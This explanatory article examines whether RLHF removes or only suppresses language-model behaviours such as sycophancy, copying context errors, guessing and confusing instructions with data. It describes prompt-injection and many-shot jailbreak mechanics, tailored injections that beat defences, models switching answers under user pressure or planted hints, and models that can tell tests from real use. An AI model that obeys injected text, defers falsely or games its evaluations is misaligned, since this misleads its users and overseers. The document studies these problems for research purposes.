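# The limits of RLHF in removing behaviours built into language models

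## How language models are trained, and what it means to remove a behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. A language model is the kind of program that runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it produces text one small piece at a time. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers use it and related methods to make models more helpful and less likely to invent facts or insult people. Critics argue that RLHF makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it from the model, so the behaviour can come back when someone words a request differently or trains the model further. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "removing" a behaviour means, which depends on how the training works.

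### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An optimiser then adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the network, to reduce the average loss. The objective has no term for truth or for what a reader wants. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

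*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a model responds to a prompt before and after further training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and an executive order, followed by fragments of website metadata. Tülu 3 405B, made by training the same base model further, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

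Once a model is in use, its weights stay fixed, but the contents of its context window change. The context window is the stretch of text the model can take in at once, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) likens to working memory. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents as one sequence, and the probabilities for the next token depend on all of it. A sampling rule then picks a token, the token joins the sequence, and the cycle repeats. The rule may always take the most probable token, or it may give less probable ones a chance, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. A single answer therefore doesn't show the full distribution the model has learned. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, a tester who reads 100 answers will miss it about 37% of the time.

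### From demonstrations to RLHF

The standard RLHF pipeline took shape at OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model, and produced a family of models called InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model trained on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with these responses, using the usual next-token loss. This teaches the model to answer a request instead of continuing the text.

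Next came the comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The scores relate to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

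Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ the score. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Because it is trained only on those choices, if contractors tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher. The choices are also noisy, since any two of the contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

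The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In essentially the notation of *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

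where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each response, so a response that has become ten times as likely contributes about $2.3\beta$ to the bill. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases the score too hard ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point; a small one gives it more room. (The objective also has an exact solution, a reweighting of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out.)

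Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons instead of people. This is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the trained model may pick up the judging model's biases. RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback are all forms of preference training.

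Developers now seldom use preference training on its own. The Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert describes it, starts with about a million demonstrations, followed by about a million preference pairs and then a short run on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which are scores computed by a check such as a unit test. The teams behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 train several specialist models and then use all of them to teach one final model. Some recipes leave preference training out. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that all its reinforcement-learning prompts had a programmatic check, so a reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes skipping the preference stage as common in work on reasoning and agents. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended quality, where no such check exists. It is therefore hard to attribute a finished model's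 behaviour to RLHF unless someone has measured the model between stages.

### What InstructGPT fixed

OpenAI wanted to correct a mismatch between GPT-3's training task, predicting the next token of a web page, and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Because of this mismatch, GPT-3 made up facts, produced toxic text and often failed to do what users asked.

The improvement in following instructions was large. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. On tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT still added invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

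When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for maximal bias, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 models of equal size. The training had made the model better at following instructions rather than less toxic in general. InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias, and it sometimes accepted a false premise in a question. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few of their training prompts contained false premises, and believed that having people write deliberately hard cases could dramatically reduce the problem. However, the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages even though more than 96% of the data were English, which suggests that training can generalise to cases it rarely covers.

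### Suppression and removal

Suppression means making a behaviour rarer on some inputs, while other inputs or modest further training can still bring it out. Removal means changing the model so that neither of these brings the behaviour back. Enough training will teach almost any behaviour to almost any model, so "modest" needs a baseline. A sensible one is the amount of training needed to instil the behaviour in a comparable model that never had it. If a treated model relearns the behaviour with much less training than that, some of it was probably still there.

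An inherent behaviour is a tendency that comes from next-token prediction or the model's architecture rather than from one removable set of examples. One example is the tendency to produce text that fits whatever is already in the context window. If a model ended every answer with a slogan it learned from one batch of advertisements, that behaviour would not be inherent, since a developer could delete the batch and train again. The critics' case is mainly about inherent behaviours.

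Four tests help distinguish suppression from removal: running the model again on the same inputs, running it on new inputs, training it further, and inspecting the network itself. By the definition above, a behaviour has been removed only if the model passes the new-inputs and further-training tests. The same-inputs test shows only that the training had some effect. Inspection gives indirect evidence, which is useful because nobody can try every input.

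### A model that agrees with a mistake

Sycophantic agreement is when a model answers a factual question correctly, the user wrongly objects, and the model apologises and changes its answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. They followed each answer with an objection such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

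So preference training made this behaviour worse, which means the behaviour is not purely inherent. A user's objection is part of the context that the next tokens have to fit, which may account for some of the sycophancy, but the jump from 12% to 32% came from the preference data. Half of the pairs took their preferred response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and their rejected response from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, the rate was 35%. It fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's responses became the preferred ones. No developer would want to train a model this way, because it rewards the answers of a much weaker model, but the result shows how far preference training can reduce the behaviour.

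The swap clearly succeeds on the same-inputs test, cutting the rate on identical questions from 12% to 0.6%. Commercial models show similar progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly lower sycophancy than in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. A good test score might therefore not carry over to ordinary conversations, although Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

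The new-inputs test involves changing the wording of the objection, the subject or the language, or putting the mistake in the first message instead of the second. Wording alone can affect the result. Blank and colleagues used 11 objections of varying force, some of which drew far more agreement than others, and their 0.6% is an average over all 11. The preference data also held almost no conversations of this kind. Only 4% of the full dataset had more than one turn, and none of the few examples with a factual correction from the user showed sycophantic agreement. The swap therefore had an effect in situations that the training had not covered. This does not establish how it would perform outside multiple-choice questions.

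He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran the further-training test on a closely related behaviour. Their prompts included a hint towards a wrong answer, for instance that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as (E). They measured how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong answer with it. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, initially did so 26.1% of the time. Training on 2,000 examples, most of which followed such hints, raised the rate to 70.3%, and supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples then cut it to 5.9%. After that, training on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning raised it to 11.1%. In a separate run, training on 2,000 examples of the old behaviour raised it to 35.5%.

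The rise to 35.5% is the weaker evidence of a relapse, because 2,000 examples of a behaviour can simply teach it. The first round of training on that many examples had taken the model to 70.3%, so if the runs were comparable, the corrected model was less easily trained into the behaviour than the original. The rise to 11.1% is smaller but stronger evidence, because the reasoning examples had nothing to do with following hints. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, however, the same unrelated training raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

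Inspection means looking at what changed inside the model. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B with its preference-tuned version using patching, which involves running both models on the same text, copying the intermediate values of one layer from one model into the other, and seeing how the output shifts. The middle layers carried most of the effect of the preference training, while early and late layers mattered little. With the agreeing model, one would copy values from the version before the correction into the version after it, layer by layer, to find where it starts giving in again. If a few middle layers account for the whole correction, much of what produced the agreement is probably still in place. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because the copied values come from the old model, so a return of the behaviour may show only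 that the later layers can still express it. Chaudhury's result also concerns human preference pairs in one small model, not agreement with mistakes.

### The critics' thesis and the opposing view

The critics hold that pretraining builds the model's tendencies and that preference training mostly selects among them. They can cite developers in support. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described RLHF as a way of unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and noted that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert quotes a stronger hypothesis from the paper *LIMA*, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, preference training should make an inherent behaviour rarer on the kinds of input it covers, but the model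 should remain capable of the behaviour and show it again when the input or the training changes. Removing the behaviour would then require other methods, such as rewards that a program can check, rules that software enforces outside the model, or changes to what the model learns in the first place.

Their opponents reply that there is no "underneath". Lin points out that instruction tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter over a neutral core. Lambert calls the *LIMA* hypothesis wrong because base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert also cites the growing share of leading models' compute that goes to this kind of training. On this view, a behaviour that survives preference training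 points to thin data, a poor reward or too little training, all of which developers can improve. A behaviour that returns after further training does not show a weakness specific to RLHF either, because further training can overwrite anything a model has learned, including what it learned in pretraining.

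## Behaviours that follow from how a model processes text

The dispute is easiest to settle for behaviours caused by how a model predicts the next token from its context. Critics can point to four such behaviours. Models continue patterns they find in the context, including patterns of error. They do better on a task when the right answer is also likely text. They guess when they could decline to answer. They also receive instructions and data through the same channel, so they can end up following instructions in text they were only meant to read.

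### Continuing the pattern in the context

In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by inferring what sort of document it is predicting. A page with three misspelt words will probably contain a fourth, so a model that allows for this predicts the page better than one that expects perfect spelling. The same skill lets a user show a model three worked examples and get a fourth in the same form, but if the examples contain mistakes, the model is likely to make more.

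Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect with a simple task. They gave the model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's own answers were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, because models generally do worse in long contexts. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this further drop.

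Models often repeat the planted mistake itself. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model repeated the planted wrong option in 70% of its errors after two planted mistakes, 90% after five and 99% after ten. If it had erred at random, it would have done so in a third of its errors. The researchers picked the planted options at random, so these were not errors the model was already likely to make.

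Deference to the user can't fully explain this behaviour, although it looks like sycophancy. Nam and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to controversial claims. The models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. They switched in 18% of responses when the context attributed the opposite view to the user, and in 28% when it presented that view as the model's own earlier reply.

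Sometimes a model continues a pattern from its own output. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reproduces a model's working on a puzzle about two-letter words, in which the model repeatedly wrote that the word was "the two letters in order". The paper explains the loop as a preference for easy, repeatable steps over harder ones that would make progress, so pattern continuation may be only part of the cause.

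Standard preference training does little to stop a model from being misled by mistakes in its context. Nam and colleagues put three wrong answers into the context and tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on questions about social situations. Its average score was 42.6%, and standard preference training with DPO raised it only to 44.2%. When they added mistakes to the contexts of the DPO training examples, so that the preferred response was the one that ignored them, the score reached 62.2%. Part of that gain came on tests whose questions the model had not trained on. However, the same change raised the score on logical reasoning by barely a point, and the training did not reliably help models correct their own errors during a live conversation. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot jailbreaking* that safety training changed where the effect of in-context examples started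 but not how steeply it grew with their number.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in the running total did not affect the recent ones they tested. On harder problems, earlier mistakes can still lower accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two failed attempts, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by around 10–20% in most of the open models. On one set of problems, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% when given a single failed attempt. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost about six points at most, and lost nothing on some sets.

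The difference probably lies in how easily a model can start again. An addition is easy to redo from scratch, but a failed proof suggests a route for the next attempt. Cheng and colleagues measured this influence on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after seeing a failed attempt were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not solve the problem. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) likewise found that an instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning models to start afresh after rejecting an attempt, but accuracy still did not return to its original level.

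### The pull of probable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "the cat" becomes "gur png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "ftq omf". The decoding steps are the same for every message and shift, so a few lines of code can do it perfectly, but a language model's accuracy can depend on both the message and the shift.

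*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from the training objective. A network trained to predict Internet text becomes sensitive to how common different word sequences are in that text, and the paper argued that this sensitivity would affect its answers even on tasks with only one right answer. For example, if a model is decoding a message and its working leaves two readings of a word about equally plausible, it will tend to choose the more common word, because its probabilities reflect how often such text occurs as well as what the working supports. This helps when the message is ordinary, but when the message is unusual, the model produces a fluent sentence that differs from the original.

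A harder test came with o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) had the preview version decode shift ciphers and grouped the results by how probable the correct message was as text. Accuracy was 92% on the most probable messages and 47% on the least probable. The model also tended to do better on probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped articles with the words before them. It tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens on the improbable cases.

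How common a task is also affects accuracy. Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 almost closed this gap, scoring 100% on the usual acronyms and 99.9% on the unusual ones, though it used far more tokens on the latter. The gap reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the message was highly probable, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the message was less probable.

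Those scores come from a September 2024 model and are a poor guide to how often today's models fail. More recent work on ciphers suggests that models struggle partly because the procedure they follow is incomplete. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which uses a model to write better instructions for a task, produced its largest gains on uncommon shifts, probably because, according to the paper, the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. The gains were uneven, however, and GPT-4o did worse with the instructions at a shift of 10.

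None of these experiments compares a model before and after preference training, so its effect is hard to isolate, but there is reason to expect it to be small. GPT-4 had gone through RLHF and still did best on the familiar cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13. A person comparing two decoded messages may not check them letter by letter, and can then give a wrong answer the higher rating because it reads more smoothly. Much of o1's improvement probably came from training on reasoning problems, which rewards correct working.

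### Guessing instead of abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Developers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and the paper offers separate explanations for why pretraining creates them and why later training leaves them in place.

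The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half of them falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible falsehoods, and reject it otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of valid statements, and $\mathrm{err}$ the rate at which the same model generates falsehoods. Then

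$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of the training distribution does.

The two ways of sorting wrongly show why the bound holds. If the model accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, each of those has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. If it rejects a tenth of the true text, a calibrated model must also place about a tenth of its output below the threshold. True statements can make up only a little of that output, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest is false.

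Birthdays are a bad case because there is no pattern to learn. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how often such questions arise, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. They call this share the singleton rate. Writing $s$ for it, they prove that with at least 99% probability

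$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \left(\frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). With 100 million examples about birthdays, a fifth of them singletons, the bracket comes to about two percentage points. A calibrated model would then give a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

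An earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from it, both of which depend on the model being calibrated. The first is that the model must sometimes hallucinate, provided the facts missing from its training data have enough combined probability. The second is that it will hallucinate at about the rate given by that combined probability.

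Base models tend to be calibrated, because any simple rescaling of their probabilities that improved calibration would also reduce the training loss. A finished assistant need not stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Losing calibration makes a lower error rate possible but does not guarantee it, since a model can also become miscalibrated by being too confident.

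Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, while abstaining earns zero, so a developer who selects for high scores also selects for guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then average $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ by answering, so it should abstain.

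Preference training can reduce hallucination, as it did with InstructGPT, or make it worse if the comparisons favour confident answers. The account of persistent guessing rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, so it doesn't establish how far hallucination would fall if developers changed the scoring. Models can also give false answers when no facts are missing. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, although the question contained the word. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly.

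### One channel for instructions and data

Suppose a developer tells an assistant to write a recipe for whatever dish the supplied text names, and the text reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The developer wants an omelette recipe, but the model may well write about yoga. Someone could exploit the same confusion by putting instructions in a web page or an email to redirect an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, which is called prompt injection.

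Chat software marks each stretch of text with a role, such as system (the developer's instructions), user, or tool (material fetched from outside), but these marks are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "write" gets the same vector in the developer's instructions as on a web page. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, then blends the vectors from the whole context, and the model's output depends on the result.

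Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make such a design perfectly safe. They begin with a guessing game. Someone picks an internal representation $z$, which comes from trusted or untrusted text with equal probability, and asks which it was. The lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)| ,$$

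where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of representations from trusted and untrusted text. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The formula is standard statistics. The best strategy is to name whichever source makes $z$ more likely, and it fails only where the other source could also have produced $z$. A distance of 0.98 leaves an error of 1%. An agent that read 10,000 passages, half of them untrusted, would then misjudge the source of about 100, even with the best possible classifier.

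The proof then shows that untrusted text must reach the computation that decides what the model does, because otherwise the model could not respond to it. Training also covers a finite number of examples, while there are endless ways of writing the same thing, so good behaviour on the examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on every rewording or encoding. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representations can guarantee that decisions such as refusing a request or using a tool depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is written. The result does not cover systems that keep instructions and data apart by construction, or that leave such decisions to a separate program.

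Much depends on whether $P$ and $Q$ overlap. They do for single tokens, since "write" has the same vector wherever it comes from. Pant and colleagues found that 62–82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary. But a model does not have to judge tokens one at a time, because by the middle layers each position holds information about the text before it, including the role marks. The paper assumes that these representations overlap but does not prove it.

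That assumption doesn't follow from the architecture. If the software prevents outside text from containing genuine role marks, an ordinary program can determine the source of every token from the sequence. A network could in principle do the same by finding the most recent mark and recording the role in one coordinate of each vector. Trusted and untrusted representations would then never coincide, even though they shared a space and went through the same layers. Pant and colleagues object that a model with such a separation could not handle user text in the same space as instructions, but a difference in one coordinate would leave the others free to represent the content.

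Their measurements do not settle the matter. They compared the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for 300 system prompts with those for 300 user messages, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then declined to 0.76 at layer 31. They interpreted this as a partial separation that the model fails to maintain. Unlike total variation distance, however, this statistic can be small for distributions that never overlap. For example, if one source produced only even numbers and the other only odd numbers over the same long range, the two would look almost identical under a smooth comparison, but checking whether a number is even would always tell them apart. The system prompts and user messages also differed in subject and style, so the measurement mixes those differences with the difference in source.

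In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five role marks in turn: system, user, tool, assistant, and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the role from the model's internal state at each token. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only how the marks changed that internal state.

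They applied the probe to GPT-OSS-20B on a conversation about gardening. With the correct marks in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. Without any marks, the figure was 83%. When they marked the entire conversation as user text, it was still 85%, and the probability of "user" was only 2%. Writing that sounded like reasoning had the same effect on the model's internal state as a reasoning mark, and the wrong mark did almost nothing to counter it.

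The result held on a larger sample, when Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output and tested four open models. The probes still put the probability of "user" at 76–88%, and that of "tool" never passed 20%. Tokens later in the context also registered less as system text, even when system marks were inserted. This may help explain why models follow long system prompts less faithfully towards the end.

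These experiments make overlap much more plausible but don't prove it. A linear probe measures only particular directions in the model's internal space. User-style text looks like user text along those directions regardless of its label, but the model could still encode the true label in another direction. A direct test would be to train new classifiers on conversational text with both correct and incorrect labels, and measure how often the best one failed. Even if it never failed, the model might not use the distinction. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.

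Preference training can teach models to use the marks much better. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) built DPO pairs from harmless examples like the omelette. Each input contains a trusted request and data with a stray instruction in it. The preferred response answers the trusted request, and the rejected one answers the stray instruction. The model being trained writes both responses itself, so the training does not also push it towards another model's style.

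An earlier training recipe had always placed the stray instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught models the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. When the last instruction was the user's own request, the model could return nothing. Moving about half of the stray instructions to the beginning raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using assistants, from 15.5% to 84.5%. A model that ignores the last instruction looks secure on any test that puts the injection there, even if it fails at ordinary tasks.

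The improved recipe worked well on most tests. In the same 70B model, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a test of following instructions amid other text, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. The training examples contained no agent tasks, so the AgentDojo result suggests that what the model learned generalised. None of eight measures of ordinary ability dropped by more than 2.7 percentage points. The model also became better at treating instructions as text. When asked to paraphrase commands without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

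Injections tailored to the trained model still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%. Chen and colleagues say they have not solved the problem. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly train models to recognise the surface features of known attacks, without changing how they identify who is speaking. The carry-over to agent tasks suggests that Meta-SecAlign does more than that, but the 47.1% success rate means that new inputs can still bring out the behaviour. By the definition used here, the behaviour is suppressed, which is still very useful.

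### Which of the four are inherent

All four tendencies are inherent in the sense that they come from next-token prediction or the architecture, but we can't tell from a behaviour's origin whether training can remove it. It is harder to determine whether a model with the same design could avoid each behaviour and still be useful.

Training can stop a model from guessing at facts it doesn't know. It can't teach the model a birthday that the data never contained, but it can teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Developers reinforce guessing whenever they score an honest "I don't know" as a failure.

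Continuing patterns is harder to classify, because a model that ignored its context would be useless. Developers want a model to follow a correct worked example but not copy a mistaken one, so it has to judge a pattern before continuing it. The small losses in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that models can largely learn to do this on problems they can solve independently. Where they can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, some tendency to copy bad attempts will probably remain.

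There is a stronger case that the preference for probable answers is inherent. When the working is uncertain, choosing the common answer is the best policy on average, so training on ordinary messages will tend to preserve the preference. It affects answers less when the working is more reliable. A model can avoid the problem on a cipher by running a short program, but the program then does the step that the model did badly.

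The single channel is the critics' strongest example, because it is part of the model's design and preference training does not change it. Training does, however, affect how badly a model confuses its sources, as the drop from 99.7% to 4.0% shows. Neither RLHF, supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can guarantee that a model will keep its sources apart on every possible input. A 4% failure rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it is too high for an assistant with access to someone's bank account.

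## Why preference training lowers a behaviour's probability without making it zero

In the exact best solution to the RLHF objective, every response the starting model could give still has some probability. Critics can therefore argue that even perfect preference training makes a behaviour rarer but never impossible. The mathematics is correct, but how much it matters depends on how small the remaining probability is and whether some context can make it large again.

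### The best possible outcome of RLHF

The objective weighs reward against the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best balance between the two is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

A response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

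The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r = \beta\ln(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z$. If we substitute this for the reward, the objective for a single prompt becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

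The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a response that was possible before training stays possible, however low its reward. Only a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to a hard constraint, would bring its probability to exactly zero. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that the same solution holds for DPO if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

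Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or split it among several if they tied. This would remove every unwanted behaviour, but also nearly everything else the model could say. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

They interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which text to expect. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly treat fine-tuning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way of conditioning a pretrained model. This supports the critics' view that preference training selects among tendencies the model already has. However, Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether conditioning accurately describes models trained with RLHF.

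### A worked example

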